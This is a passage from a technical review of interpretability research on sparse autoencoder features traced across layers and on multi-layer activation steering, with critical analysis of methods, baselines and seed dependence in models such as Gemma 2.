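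Activations would provide a second measure that doesn't need raters. When a concept narrows, the later feature should be active on a subset of the earlier feature's tokens, which gives high necessity and low sufficiency. Broadening gives the opposite. Comparing the two scores for every link would avoid the bias of searching for high necessity alone.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have combined random starting features, forward tracing and blind ratings. The closest on forward tracing is *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which used decoder similarity to follow features forward from layer 0 of Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 2–3% of features at any layer matched one at the next layer, and 98.2% of the layer 0 features lasted for three layers or fewer. The study did not measure how specific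 the features became. If language-model features were that short-lived, few chains would be long enough to test for narrowing. However, the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found in Gemma 2 kept similar labels for about five layers.

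## Steering with features from several layers

Laptev and colleagues also used flow graphs to steer Gemma 2 2B, changing its internal state during generation so that the text contained more or less of a chosen topic. Steering with SAE features usually changes the state at one layer, and a large change there can garble the text because later layers receive a state unlike those they normally process. A flow graph contains related features from many layers, and Laptev and colleagues expected small changes at several layers to disrupt the text less than one large change. To their knowledge, nobody had steered with SAE features from different layers before.

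### From a graph to an intervention

The researchers start with a few features whose Neuronpedia labels fit the topic. They build a flow graph from each one and remove its weak links, using the steering cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.15 in the promotion tests. For suppression, they also read the labels along the graph. They keep features whose meaning stays relevant to the topic, and otherwise continue searching until they are satisfied with the set.

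They then compared two ways of using the set. Single-layer steering changes only the chosen features at one layer $\ell$, while cumulative steering also changes those at every earlier layer.

To suppress a topic, they rescaled each feature's contribution by a factor $r$, as in the removal experiment, which affects only the tokens where the feature is active. To promote a topic, they added the decoder directions at every token, whether or not the features were active:

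$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \sum_i s_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the state at one layer, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a chosen feature's direction at that layer, and $s_i$ is its strength. The method also uses folding, which gives features with higher activation thresholds a larger push.

A graph with many features would need many separate strengths, so Laptev and colleagues set them all from one number, $s$. If the graph runs from layer $\ell_{\text{start}}$ to layer $\ell_{\text{end}}$, the strength at layer $\ell$ follows one of three schedules:

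$$\text{constant: } s_\ell = s$$

$$\text{linear: } s_\ell = s + (s^* - s)\,\frac{\ell - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\ell_{\text{end}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}$$

$$\text{exponential: } s_\ell = s\,e^{\alpha \ell}$$

The linear schedule changes the steering strength from $s$ at the first layer to $s^*$ at the last. The exponential schedule reduces the strength with depth when $\alpha$ is negative. The reasoning is that each layer should add less as more of the layers before it have already steered the state. The values $s^* = 1$ and $\alpha = -0.05$ were chosen after reading a small batch of generated texts.

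Suppose a graph has one feature per layer from layer 8 to layer 16, and $s = 5$. Leaving folding aside, the strengths are:

| Layer | Constant | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Total over nine layers | 45 | 27 | 24.9 |

Steering only at layer 12 with the same $s$ would add at most 5 in total. If the nine directions were nearly the same and no layer cancelled them, cumulative steering would push the state five to nine times as far. A comparison at equal $s$ would therefore mostly reflect the difference in strength between the two interventions.

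### Suppressing a scientific topic

The suppression test targeted a theme called "Scientific concepts and entities", which covers subjects such as black holes and quantum mechanics. It began with ten features, including the layer 24 feature from the particle physics graph. Nine came from layers 18 to 24, and one came from layer 3.

The model continued a single prompt, "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", for up to 96 tokens. GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 5 for coherence and for the presence of the topic. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the suppression score is

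$$(1 - \text{topic}) \times \text{coherence}.$$

A fluent text with a topic rating of 4 out of 5 scores $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$. If steering lowers the topic rating to 1 and coherence to 4, the score rises to $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. Gibberish scores close to 0, even though it doesn't mention physics.

Cumulative steering scored higher than single-layer steering. Interventions that used the added features also scored higher than suppressing only the ten starting features across different values of $r$, so the result depended less on the choice of $r$. In the single-layer tests, a larger $r$ worked better, but the best layer was then earlier in the model. "Larger" presumably means stronger suppression here, since an $r$ above 1 would amplify the features.

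Laptev and colleagues suggest that later layers can recover general linguistic information when features are removed early. They connect this with self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for damage to earlier ones. Self-repair could also work against suppression, because later layers might restore the topic if features are removed at only one early layer. Removing features at many layers would counter that. The experiment didn't measure either effect.

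The judge's coherence rating covers grammar and clarity but not relevance to the prompt, so a well-written paragraph about gardening would get the top coherence rating even if the prompt asked about theoretical physics. The judge also rated two neighboring topics, famous scientists and research methods. Those ratings could show whether the intervention removed more than intended, but the published analysis discusses only the target topic.

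The baseline is hard to interpret too. Laptev and colleagues call it single-layer steering of the initial features, but those ten features come from seven different layers. If the baseline suppressed all ten at once, it was also a multi-layer intervention and differed from the multi-layer method mainly in the number of features.

### Promoting a topic

To test promotion, the researchers used four layer 12 features that Chalnev and colleagues had used before, concerning anger and frustration, mental health, weddings, and religion. The model continued the prompt "I think" for up to 36 tokens. The judge again rated coherence and topic, and was told to count any text with an explainable connection to the topic. If the topic were the history of Rome, for example, a text with a lot of Latin would count.

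Cumulative steering usually made the topic stronger but could make the text less coherent. Part of the reason may be that promotion adds its full amount at every layer, even if the topic is already strong. Suppression, by contrast, rescales features, so it changes less at later layers once an early removal has weakened the features there.

Steering with the religion feature sometimes moved the text toward biblical language, and the feature's graph has related features in earlier layers. Laptev and colleagues take this, along with the fashion features in the London graph, as a sign that flow graphs can help explain what steering will do. In both cases, they had already seen the steering result or knew of it from earlier work. A stronger test would be to predict an unexpected side effect from the graph and then steer to see whether it appears.

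All four starting features were at layer 12, but the best single layer for steering was sometimes a different one. Another experiment promoted the theme "Research methodology and experimentation", using the physics prompt and ten starting features from layers 12 to 25. The best results came from features at layer 5, which the researchers had found only by tracing the graphs.

The strength settings may have favored that layer. For single-layer steering, Laptev and colleagues used $s = 8$ and $\alpha = -0.05$. If the exponential schedule applied as written, the strength was

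$$8\,e^{-0.05 \times 5} \approx 6.2 \text{ at layer 5}, \qquad 8\,e^{-0.05 \times 24} \approx 2.4 \text{ at layer 24}.$$

Layer 5 therefore got about 2.6 times the strength of layer 24, where four of the starting features were. Folding would offset some of this difference, because thresholds tend to grow with depth. Cumulative steering used $s = 3$ and $\alpha = -0.25$, which concentrates the strength even more in the early layers. With one feature per layer, layers 0 to 5 would get 78% of the total. The number of chosen features also varied between layers. Laptev and colleagues say they did not tune the settings properly and that another conclusion is possible. The case still shows that tracing can find early features that influence a topic, which a search limited to the starting layers would miss.

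### The graph or the extra layers

These experiments cover one small model, two prompts and six themes. The researchers hand-picked the starting features and, for two themes, features from the graphs as well. The paper doesn't state how many texts the model generated at each setting, which matters because sampled texts can differ a lot. The paper gives reasonable evidence that steering at several layers can work better than steering at one, but much less evidence that the links in a flow graph are the reason.

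Cumulative steering changes more layers, uses more features and usually applies more total strength. Any of these could improve the result even without a graph. Features matched by cosine similarity are also chosen because they resemble the starting feature. Adding a predecessor with a cosine of 0.8 at strength 5 moves the state by 4 along the starting feature's direction, so adding the extra features may largely amount to steering more strongly with the starting feature.

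A test could compare the graph's features with four substitutes at the same layers:

- the starting feature's direction, repeated at every layer
- features that a researcher finds at each layer by searching the labels, without tracing links
- features for unrelated topics, in the same numbers
- several features similar to the starting one, all from its own layer and applied only there

The most informative comparison is with a single direction repeated across layers. If it steered as well as the features linked by the graph, the other layers' dictionaries would have added nothing. If features found by searching labels worked as well, the graph would still save some searching, but its links would not make the steering better. A comparison with several features from the same layer would separate the benefit of using several similar directions from the benefit of using several layers. Every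 version would also have to change the model's output by the same amount overall, because a stronger intervention usually produces more of the topic.

None of the later studies makes this full comparison, but several cover parts of it. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) compared single-layer and multi-layer versions of contrastive activation addition (CAA). CAA takes the model's average state on texts that show a behavior, subtracts its average state on texts that don't, and steers with the difference. Both versions changed the behavior and kept the text fluent in five settings, and the multi-layer version had the larger effect in four of them. On one toxicity dataset with Gemma 2 2B, for example, the single-layer version reduced toxicity by 0.022 and the multi-layer version by 0.070. CAA needs no SAE or graph, so extra layers can produce a gain of this kind by themselves.

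Steering at several layers doesn't always work better than steering at one. *First-Order Steering* (2026), which derives steering vectors from changes in a model's weights, compared steering at one layer with steering at all layers. The average rate at which models followed the target behavior rose from 64.7% to 81.2% for a Qwen model, barely changed for a Gemma model (32.0% to 34.3%), and fell from 42.5% to 35.4% for a Mistral model.

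The choice of layers can matter more than their number. In one example from *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026), steering all 32 layers raised the probability of the desired answer from 8% to 16%, while steering only layers 19 to 21 raised it to 100%. In other examples, steering all 32 layers worked better than steering a chosen three.

Similar features from one layer can also help. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) selected SAE features for steering with four standard methods. They then replaced some of the lower-ranked features with ones that had high cosine similarity to the top-ranked features, keeping the total number fixed. Average success rates rose by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points across all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method. Some of the benefit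 of a flow graph could therefore come from using several similar directions, regardless of their layer.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, offer a possible reason. Pushing the state along one feature's direction also moves it along similar directions, so a feature with many close neighbors may activate several related features at once. They measured how strongly they had to push each feature to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features in crowded neighborhoods tended to need less strength. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the 2B model, it was −0.288 at layer 20 and vanished at layer 24. Crowding predicts how features rank by required strength much better than it predicts the exact strength each one needs.

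Saadatinia and colleagues also provide the best evidence for using cosine similarity. Their own method builds on the idea of a flow graph but adds two requirements that take text to check. Linked features must be active on the same input, and the link must occur more often in texts with the target behavior than in texts without it. At each layer it steers (6, 12, 18 and 24 in Gemma 2 2B), the method averages the directions of the linked features and adds the result to the state.

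Dropping or reversing the cosine requirement made the text lose its fluency on the hardest behaviors. Similar directions therefore seem to make multi-layer steering more stable, at least when the features are also active together. Of the nine methods compared, only the full method had an effect and kept the text fluent in all eight combinations of model and dataset. It had the largest effect in three of them. The study didn't compare it with the purely weight-based graphs of Laptev and colleagues, so the results don't show how much the added requirements based on text help.

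### How good SAE steering is in the first place

Instead of steering with internal directions, a user who wants a text about weddings can ask the model for one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with prompting, fine-tuning and several other methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It used 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE features, at each of two layers per model.

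The models answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to bring in a concept. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any zero makes the score zero. Unlike the coherence rating in the 2025 suppression test, this score penalizes a fluent answer that ignores the request.

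Prompting averaged 0.894 and SAE steering 0.165. Even DiffMean, which uses the same simple difference of averages as CAA, did better, with 0.239. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor SAE result to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. They tested only one feature at one layer at a time, so the benchmark doesn't cover flow graphs, but it does show that multi-layer steering had a low baseline to beat.

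Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that much of the problem lies in which features researchers choose. Some features mainly detect patterns in the input, while others mainly affect what the model writes next. To find the second kind, they first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the tokens that the direction promotes most. They then strengthen the feature on a neutral prompt and check whether those tokens become more likely. For the highest-ranked of these tokens, let $p$ be its probability, $r$ its rank among all tokens and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in

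$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

when the feature is strengthened.

A layer 22 feature for "hair" has an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A layer 8 feature that detects the word "primary" has an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it has no useful effect, and eventually the model starts repeating "school", as though continuing from "primary".

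The table compares results on *AxBench* for Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as Arad and colleagues measured it | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the original benchmark figures. Compared with their own unfiltered results, selecting features raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered average also excludes concepts whose features fail the cut-off, and those may be harder to steer.

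In their results, most features in the first half of both Gemma models have output scores near zero, and high scores appear mainly in the last third. Tracing a feature backward through a flow graph therefore adds mostly low-scoring features, which tend to steer poorly. The success at layer 5 doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the output score measures whether a feature promotes its own tokens, and an early feature could change the topic by affecting what later layers compute. One could combine the two ideas by tracing a graph and then dropping the predecessors that have little effect on the output. Arad and colleagues steered with one feature at a time and left combinations of features as an open problem.

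Better feature labels may improve steering as much as testing how features affect the output does. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A feature got a label such as "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. With labels from several of the sites, SAE steering came close to LoRA fine-tuning on *AxBench* but did worse than prompting. They also used the output score to select features, but leaving it out made only a modest difference.

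This matters for the 2025 experiments because Neuronpedia labels guided the choice of both the starting features and the traced ones. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the language model acting as judge gave a concept rating of 0 to some texts that clearly matched a feature's label. Laptev and colleagues used the same kind of judge.

### Sparse-to-sparse learning

Flow graphs link features from SAEs that never had to agree with each other. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, instead train the features of each layer to predict those of the next. The method, which they call S2S, uses a network for each layer that resembles a transcoder but predicts the whole state after the layer. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the state entering layer $t$, then

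$$\mathbf{z}_t = \text{TopK}(E_t\mathbf{h}_t + \mathbf{b}_t), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}_{t+1} = D_t\mathbf{z}_t + \mathbf{c}_t.$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}_t$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{t+1}$ is the predicted state after the layer.

Training has two phases. In the first, each network learns to predict the next state itself, with 64 active features. The last layer's network learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. In the second phase, the number of active features drops to 32, and training goes through the layers from last to first. The predicted state passes through the next layer's encoder, which no longer changes, and the loss compares the resulting features with the real ones:

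$$\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{t+1} = \text{TopK}(E_{t+1}\hat{\mathbf{h}}_{t+1} + \mathbf{b}_{t+1}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_t = \|\hat{\mathbf{z}}_{t+1} - \mathbf{z}_{t+1}\|_2^2.$$

In backward training, the last layer first learns features that matter for the output, and each earlier layer then learns features that predict them. In GPT-2 Large, steering changed the predicted probability of positive sentiment by 0.197 with backward training, 0.174 with forward training and 0.160 with a random order.

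Kaneko and colleagues trained S2S on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, with a billion tokens of text. Training S2S for Gemma 2 2B took 12.3 hours on one GPU, compared with 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs and 50 hours for end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output as well as its states.

To follow a feature forward, the method multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the next layer's encoder and takes the next-layer feature with the largest absolute result as the successor. Dividing that result by the sum over all features in the next layer gives the successor's share, which measures how concentrated the link is. In GPT-2 Large, a layer 14 feature for praise such as "excellent performance" has a clear successor at each step to layer 17, with shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27. An even spread over the 20,480 features would give each one a share of about 0.00005.

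In one of the other chains, a feature for speech splits into one for what someone said and one for who said it. In another, several attribution features merge. A feature for local grammar gradually loses its successor, as its largest share falls from 0.17 to 0.07. Across 20 four-step chains, the average share fell from 0.28 to 0.24 for S2S and from 0.17 to 0.15 for end-to-end SAEs.

Training rewards agreement between neighboring layers, so concentrated links are partly expected. Kaneko and colleagues therefore ran a small test of whether linked features also have similar meanings. One language model described 50 features at layer 17 and the strongest match of each. Another compared the two descriptions in each pair, without being told which method had produced the pair. It labeled 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random pairs as referring to the same concept.

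Some of the agreement between neighboring layers would exist without any training for it, because the residual stream changes slowly. A baseline that measures this effect uses one layer's unchanged state as the prediction for the next. In the test of how well one layer's feature values predict the next layer's, this baseline reached an $R^2$ of 0.323, compared with 0.587 for S2S.

For steering, Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven other ways to learn features, including ordinary SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders. For each feature, they subtracted its average activation on one set of texts, such as negative film reviews, from its average on a contrasting set. They then multiplied these differences by a strength $\alpha$ and added them to the feature activations at every layer.

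Their comparison controls for total strength, which the 2025 experiments did not. The same $\alpha$ can have a small effect with one method and a large effect with another. They therefore measured how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $p$ holds the probabilities at $\alpha = 0$ and $q$ holds the probabilities under steering. For each method, $\alpha$ was set so that the average divergence was 0.05 per token. The evaluation then measured how much each method changed the sentiment of generated text and how much it improved accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

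S2S did best in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and in 12 of them it was significantly better than every other method. The exception was sentiment in Pythia-160M, where end-to-end SAEs led 0.158 to 0.152. In Gemma 2 2B, S2S changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.213, compared with 0.193 for end-to-end SAEs and 0.161 for ordinary SAEs. The ranking of the methods was the same at divergences of 0.01 and 0.10.

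These changes are measured against a model that already runs through the learned features at every layer. Even without steering, running GPT-2 Large this way raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 6.8%. The tests cover only two attributes and use only English text.

The steering results don't depend on the feature chains, because Kaneko and colleagues chose features separately at each layer, by their activations on contrasting texts, without using the links between layers. Every method steered at all layers, so the comparison doesn't show whether steering at many layers works better than steering at one. It supports the narrower conclusion that features trained to predict the next layer's features are better for steering than features trained only to reconstruct a state.

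Kaneko and colleagues did not test cosine flow graphs for tracing features or for steering, but their protocol would suit such a test. Researchers could start from the same features in ordinary SAEs, trace cosine matches through the other layers, and steer with those matches at a strength that gives the same divergence as S2S and as repeating the starting direction at every layer.

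## Does a direction keep its meaning from layer to layer?

Cosine matching assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, that the direction for a concept turns only slightly from one layer to the next, and that each layer's SAE reliably finds that direction. The architecture supports the first assumption within the residual stream, because every block adds its output to the same vector. It doesn't guarantee the second, because an MLP can read a concept along one direction and write it back along another, and the sum of the two copies points somewhere in between. The third depends on how SAEs train rather than on the language model.

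### Chance and accumulated error

In $n$ dimensions, the probability that a random direction has a cosine above $t$ with a given target is at most $e^{-nt^2/2}$. Among $N$ random directions, the expected number above $t$ is therefore at most $Ne^{-nt^2/2}$. This falls to one when

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16384}{2304}} \approx 0.09.$$

This is slightly above the typical best score of 0.08 because the bound is loose. Dictionary size matters little, and with a million features the formula gives 0.11.

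Real decoder directions are less evenly spread than random ones, which raises the chance level. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated that the GPT-2 SAE features that varied most between training runs have directions that effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions. The same share in Gemma 2 2B would raise the chance level only from 0.09 to 0.12. A score of 0.5 would be likely by chance only if the directions fit into fewer than about 80 dimensions.

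A component shared by many features would matter more. If every direction has a cosine of 0.5 with one common direction and is otherwise random, any two of them have a cosine of about 0.25, which is above the 0.15 cut-off that Laptev and colleagues used for module features in steering.

Features with similarity scores well above chance can also have little to do with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared two SAEs for the same layer of Pythia-160M. One matched pair had a similarity of 0.44, while the formula above gives a chance level of 0.16 for dictionaries of that size. One feature's label concerns abbreviated references in legal citations, and the other's is "punctuation marks". They chose this example partly because the second label was poor, so the pair isn't typical.

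Errors also accumulate along a chain. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees. If three such links all turn the same way, the first and last directions are 78 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.22. With four links, the angle can exceed 90 degrees, so the links guarantee no similarity at all. If instead each turn is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply:

| Links of 0.9 | Lowest possible cosine between the ends | Cosine if the turns are perpendicular |
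|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | below 0 | 0.66 |
| 10 | below 0 | 0.35 |
| 25 | below 0 | 0.07 |

A full trace through Gemma 2 2B has 25 links. Even if each turn were perpendicular to all the earlier ones, the first and last directions would be less similar to each other than the target is to the closest of 16,384 random directions. To guarantee a cosine of at least 0.5 between the first and last directions, each link would need a cosine of at least 0.999.

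A chain can be correct even if the cosine between its first and last features is low. The direction may have turned while the concept stayed the same, and chaining is meant to follow such turns. But the chain could also have moved to a different concept in small steps, and the cosines would look the same.

### How far directions drift

Separate SAEs for each layer can't easily measure drift, because someone first has to decide which features in the two dictionaries are the same. If cosine similarity makes that decision, features that have turned a long way never enter the comparison. Crosscoders avoid this problem by learning one set of features for several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define them by

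$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} E^{\ell}\mathbf{x}^{\ell} + \mathbf{b}\Big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\ell} = D^{\ell}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{c}^{\ell}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the state at layer $\ell$. A feature has one activation per token, computed from all the layers together, but a separate decoder direction for each layer. Two directions belong to the same feature because they share an activation, whether or not they are similar.

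Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, it had a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs. The separate SAEs must therefore repeat much of their content from layer to layer. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often gradually.

The features' directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. The amount of drift varied widely between features. One kept a fairly stable direction wherever it was strong, while another persisted through the whole model as its direction changed rapidly. The authors describe the work as preliminary. They plot individual features rather than an average angle, so the results don't give an expected cosine per layer.

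Another of their experiments points to a cause. They trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream just before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Some features appeared only in the stream, some only in the output, and some in both. For features that appeared in both, each feature's two directions were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was fairly low and varied a lot. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass many features along without changing them, but write them in a different direction.

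This would mislead a flow graph. Suppose that the stream holds a concept along $\mathbf{u}$ with strength 4, and the MLP adds a copy of it along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{v}$ with strength 3. The new direction is

$$\frac{4\mathbf{u} + 3\mathbf{v}}{5} = 0.8\,\mathbf{u} + 0.6\,\mathbf{v},$$

so $s^{(R)} = 0.8$ and $s^{(M)} = 0.6$. The graph would show a processed feature, although the concept hasn't changed. The scores would be identical if $\mathbf{v}$ were a refinement that turned "animal" into "bird".

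Crosscoders have a weakness of their own. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained them on eight middle layers of four models, including Gemma 2 2B. The features had decoder vectors of similar length at nearly all eight layers, which suggested that they spanned those layers. To test this, the researchers replaced the state at one layer with zeros and measured the relative change $S_\ell$ in a feature's activation. They define functional coherence as

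$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell}.$$

The coherence ranges from 1, when the feature depends on only one layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any of the other seven changes it by 10%, the coherence is $(0.8 + 7 \times 0.1)/0.8 \approx 1.9$. The measured average was about 2, while the equivalent measure based on decoder vector lengths averaged more than 7.

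If a feature's activation depends on layer 5, its decoder vector at layer 9 describes what the layer 9 state tends to contain when the feature is active. That could include related content the model added between those layers, so some of the drift in the 2024 study may not be drift of the concept itself. The problem may be smaller in the 2024 crosscoders than in *fmxcoders*, because the 2024 training penalized long decoder vectors at every layer and the training loss in *fmxcoders* does not.

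To make features depend on more layers, Demou and colleagues built each feature's weights at all layers from a small set of shared components and hid each layer's state from the encoder 5% of the time during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled average functional coherence. In Gemma 2 2B, they also raised the number of features that GPT-4o mini judged to represent a meaningful concept from 405 to 3,319.

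Features for US states and cities, or for verbs such as "lobbying" and "pleaded", depended on almost all eight layers, while those for digits and closing brackets depended on one. This is encouraging for tracing concepts, but the results come from one training run per variant. The study also measured how many layers a feature uses, not how much its direction changes between layers.

Training one SAE on several layers is another way to test whether directions turn slowly, because each feature then has a single direction for all those layers. Lawson and colleagues used one SAE for the entire model. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) trained one for each group of neighboring layers in three Pythia models. They grouped layers by the average angle between the layers' states, and chose the number of groups to keep the average of each group's largest angle small.

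Sharing SAEs across groups of layers cut training compute by up to half with only a slight loss of reconstruction quality. The shared SAEs for Pythia-160M left 10.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.5% for smaller SAEs trained on each layer separately with the same total compute. Reconstruction became worse as the groups covered more distant layers. Ghilardi and colleagues left out the last layer because its errors followed a different pattern, which they attribute to its closeness to the model's output.

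These results are consistent with a feature's direction turning slowly over a few layers, but they don't prove it. A shared SAE with thousands of features can store the same concept twice, with one direction for the earlier layers in the group and another for the later ones, and still reconstruct both sets of layers well.

### Two dictionaries for the same layer

Even if a concept's direction stayed the same from layer to layer, a cosine match would require both SAEs to find it. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order but different random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was larger, at 131,000 features.

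Many of the unshared features had labels that predicted their activations well, so they weren't just noise. Even with nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Overlap was also lower in the early layers, where researchers use a flow graph to look for a concept's origin.

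Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They concluded that the good matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers of Gemma 2 probably depend on this choice. Two SAEs that start with the same columns and train on similar states are more likely to learn the same features. In the extreme case, a feature that never activates may keep its starting column, which would give it a near-perfect match at other layers without representing anything.

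Laptev and colleagues used the same residual-stream and MLP dictionaries, so the concern applies to their scores too. Shared initialization might also help explain why attention predecessors were rare in Gemma, since the attention SAEs came from a separate training run. Retraining the dictionaries of two neighboring layers from different seeds would show how much of the similarity comes from the shared initialization.

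Gerasimov and colleagues measured how much individual features depend on the random seed. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature had a match in the other runs, counting only decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. In a test with longer training, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%.

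These figures imply that even if two neighboring layers were identical, only about 75% of features would have a match with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or higher when the layers' SAEs started from different seeds. A missing match between different layers therefore isn't clear evidence that the model dropped or changed the feature.

Features that don't reappear are active less often than stable ones, and removing them does much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They also tend to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues matched features between neighboring layers of GPT-2, most of the matches were among stable features.

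Unstable features vary from run to run, but the space they span stays much the same. The researchers suggest that SAEs often find the same region but divide it differently. They reproduced this effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

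Suppose that a circular concept, such as the days of the week, occupies the same plane at two layers, and each layer's SAE covers it with four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. One set can be rotated by up to 45 degrees relative to the other, so the best cosine can be as low as 0.71. With three evenly spaced directions each, it can be as low as 0.5. The flow graph would then show a weak link even though the concept's representation had not changed.

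### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream become extremely large on certain tokens. These values, called massive activations, can make almost all of the stream's variance lie along a single direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

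An SAE can reconstruct such a direction in many ways. For example, suppose a state is (12, 0), where the first coordinate is the dominant direction. One feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 12 reconstructs it exactly. So do two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with activation 10, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK training doesn't penalize large activations, so it favors neither solution, and different runs can learn different ones. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, whose total activation is 12 rather than 20.

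Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one hurt the model's predictions. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features, depending on the model, had no match of 0.7 in an SAE from another seed. The average for GPT-2 was about 47. Among 50 random features, 19 to 27 would have had no such match. Adding a small L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top features with a match from 6% to 95%.

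Gemma 2 is an exception. Its dominant direction is weaker, and 87% of the top features in the 2B model and 92% in the 9B model had a match, compared with 56% in Llama-3.1-8B. The published flow graphs therefore probably don't have this problem.

Massive activations could also create false links in other models. Features that help reconstruct the dominant direction all point partly along it. If that direction is the same at two layers, these features will resemble each other across layers even if they are otherwise unrelated. These features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but a researcher who starts from the most important features would pick many of them.

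One remedy is to rank only features without a noticeable component along the dominant direction. Another is to remove that direction from the states before training the SAE and add it back afterwards. With the second, 73% to 99.5% of the top features had a match in the affected models. It doesn't solve seed dependence in general, since the share of features with a match across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

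The dictionaries for Gemma 3 may need more care than those for Gemma 2. Excluding the dominant direction about doubles the typical share of variance left unexplained in *Gemma Scope 2*, but makes almost no difference in *Gemma Scope* and *Llama Scope*.

### Similar directions with different effects

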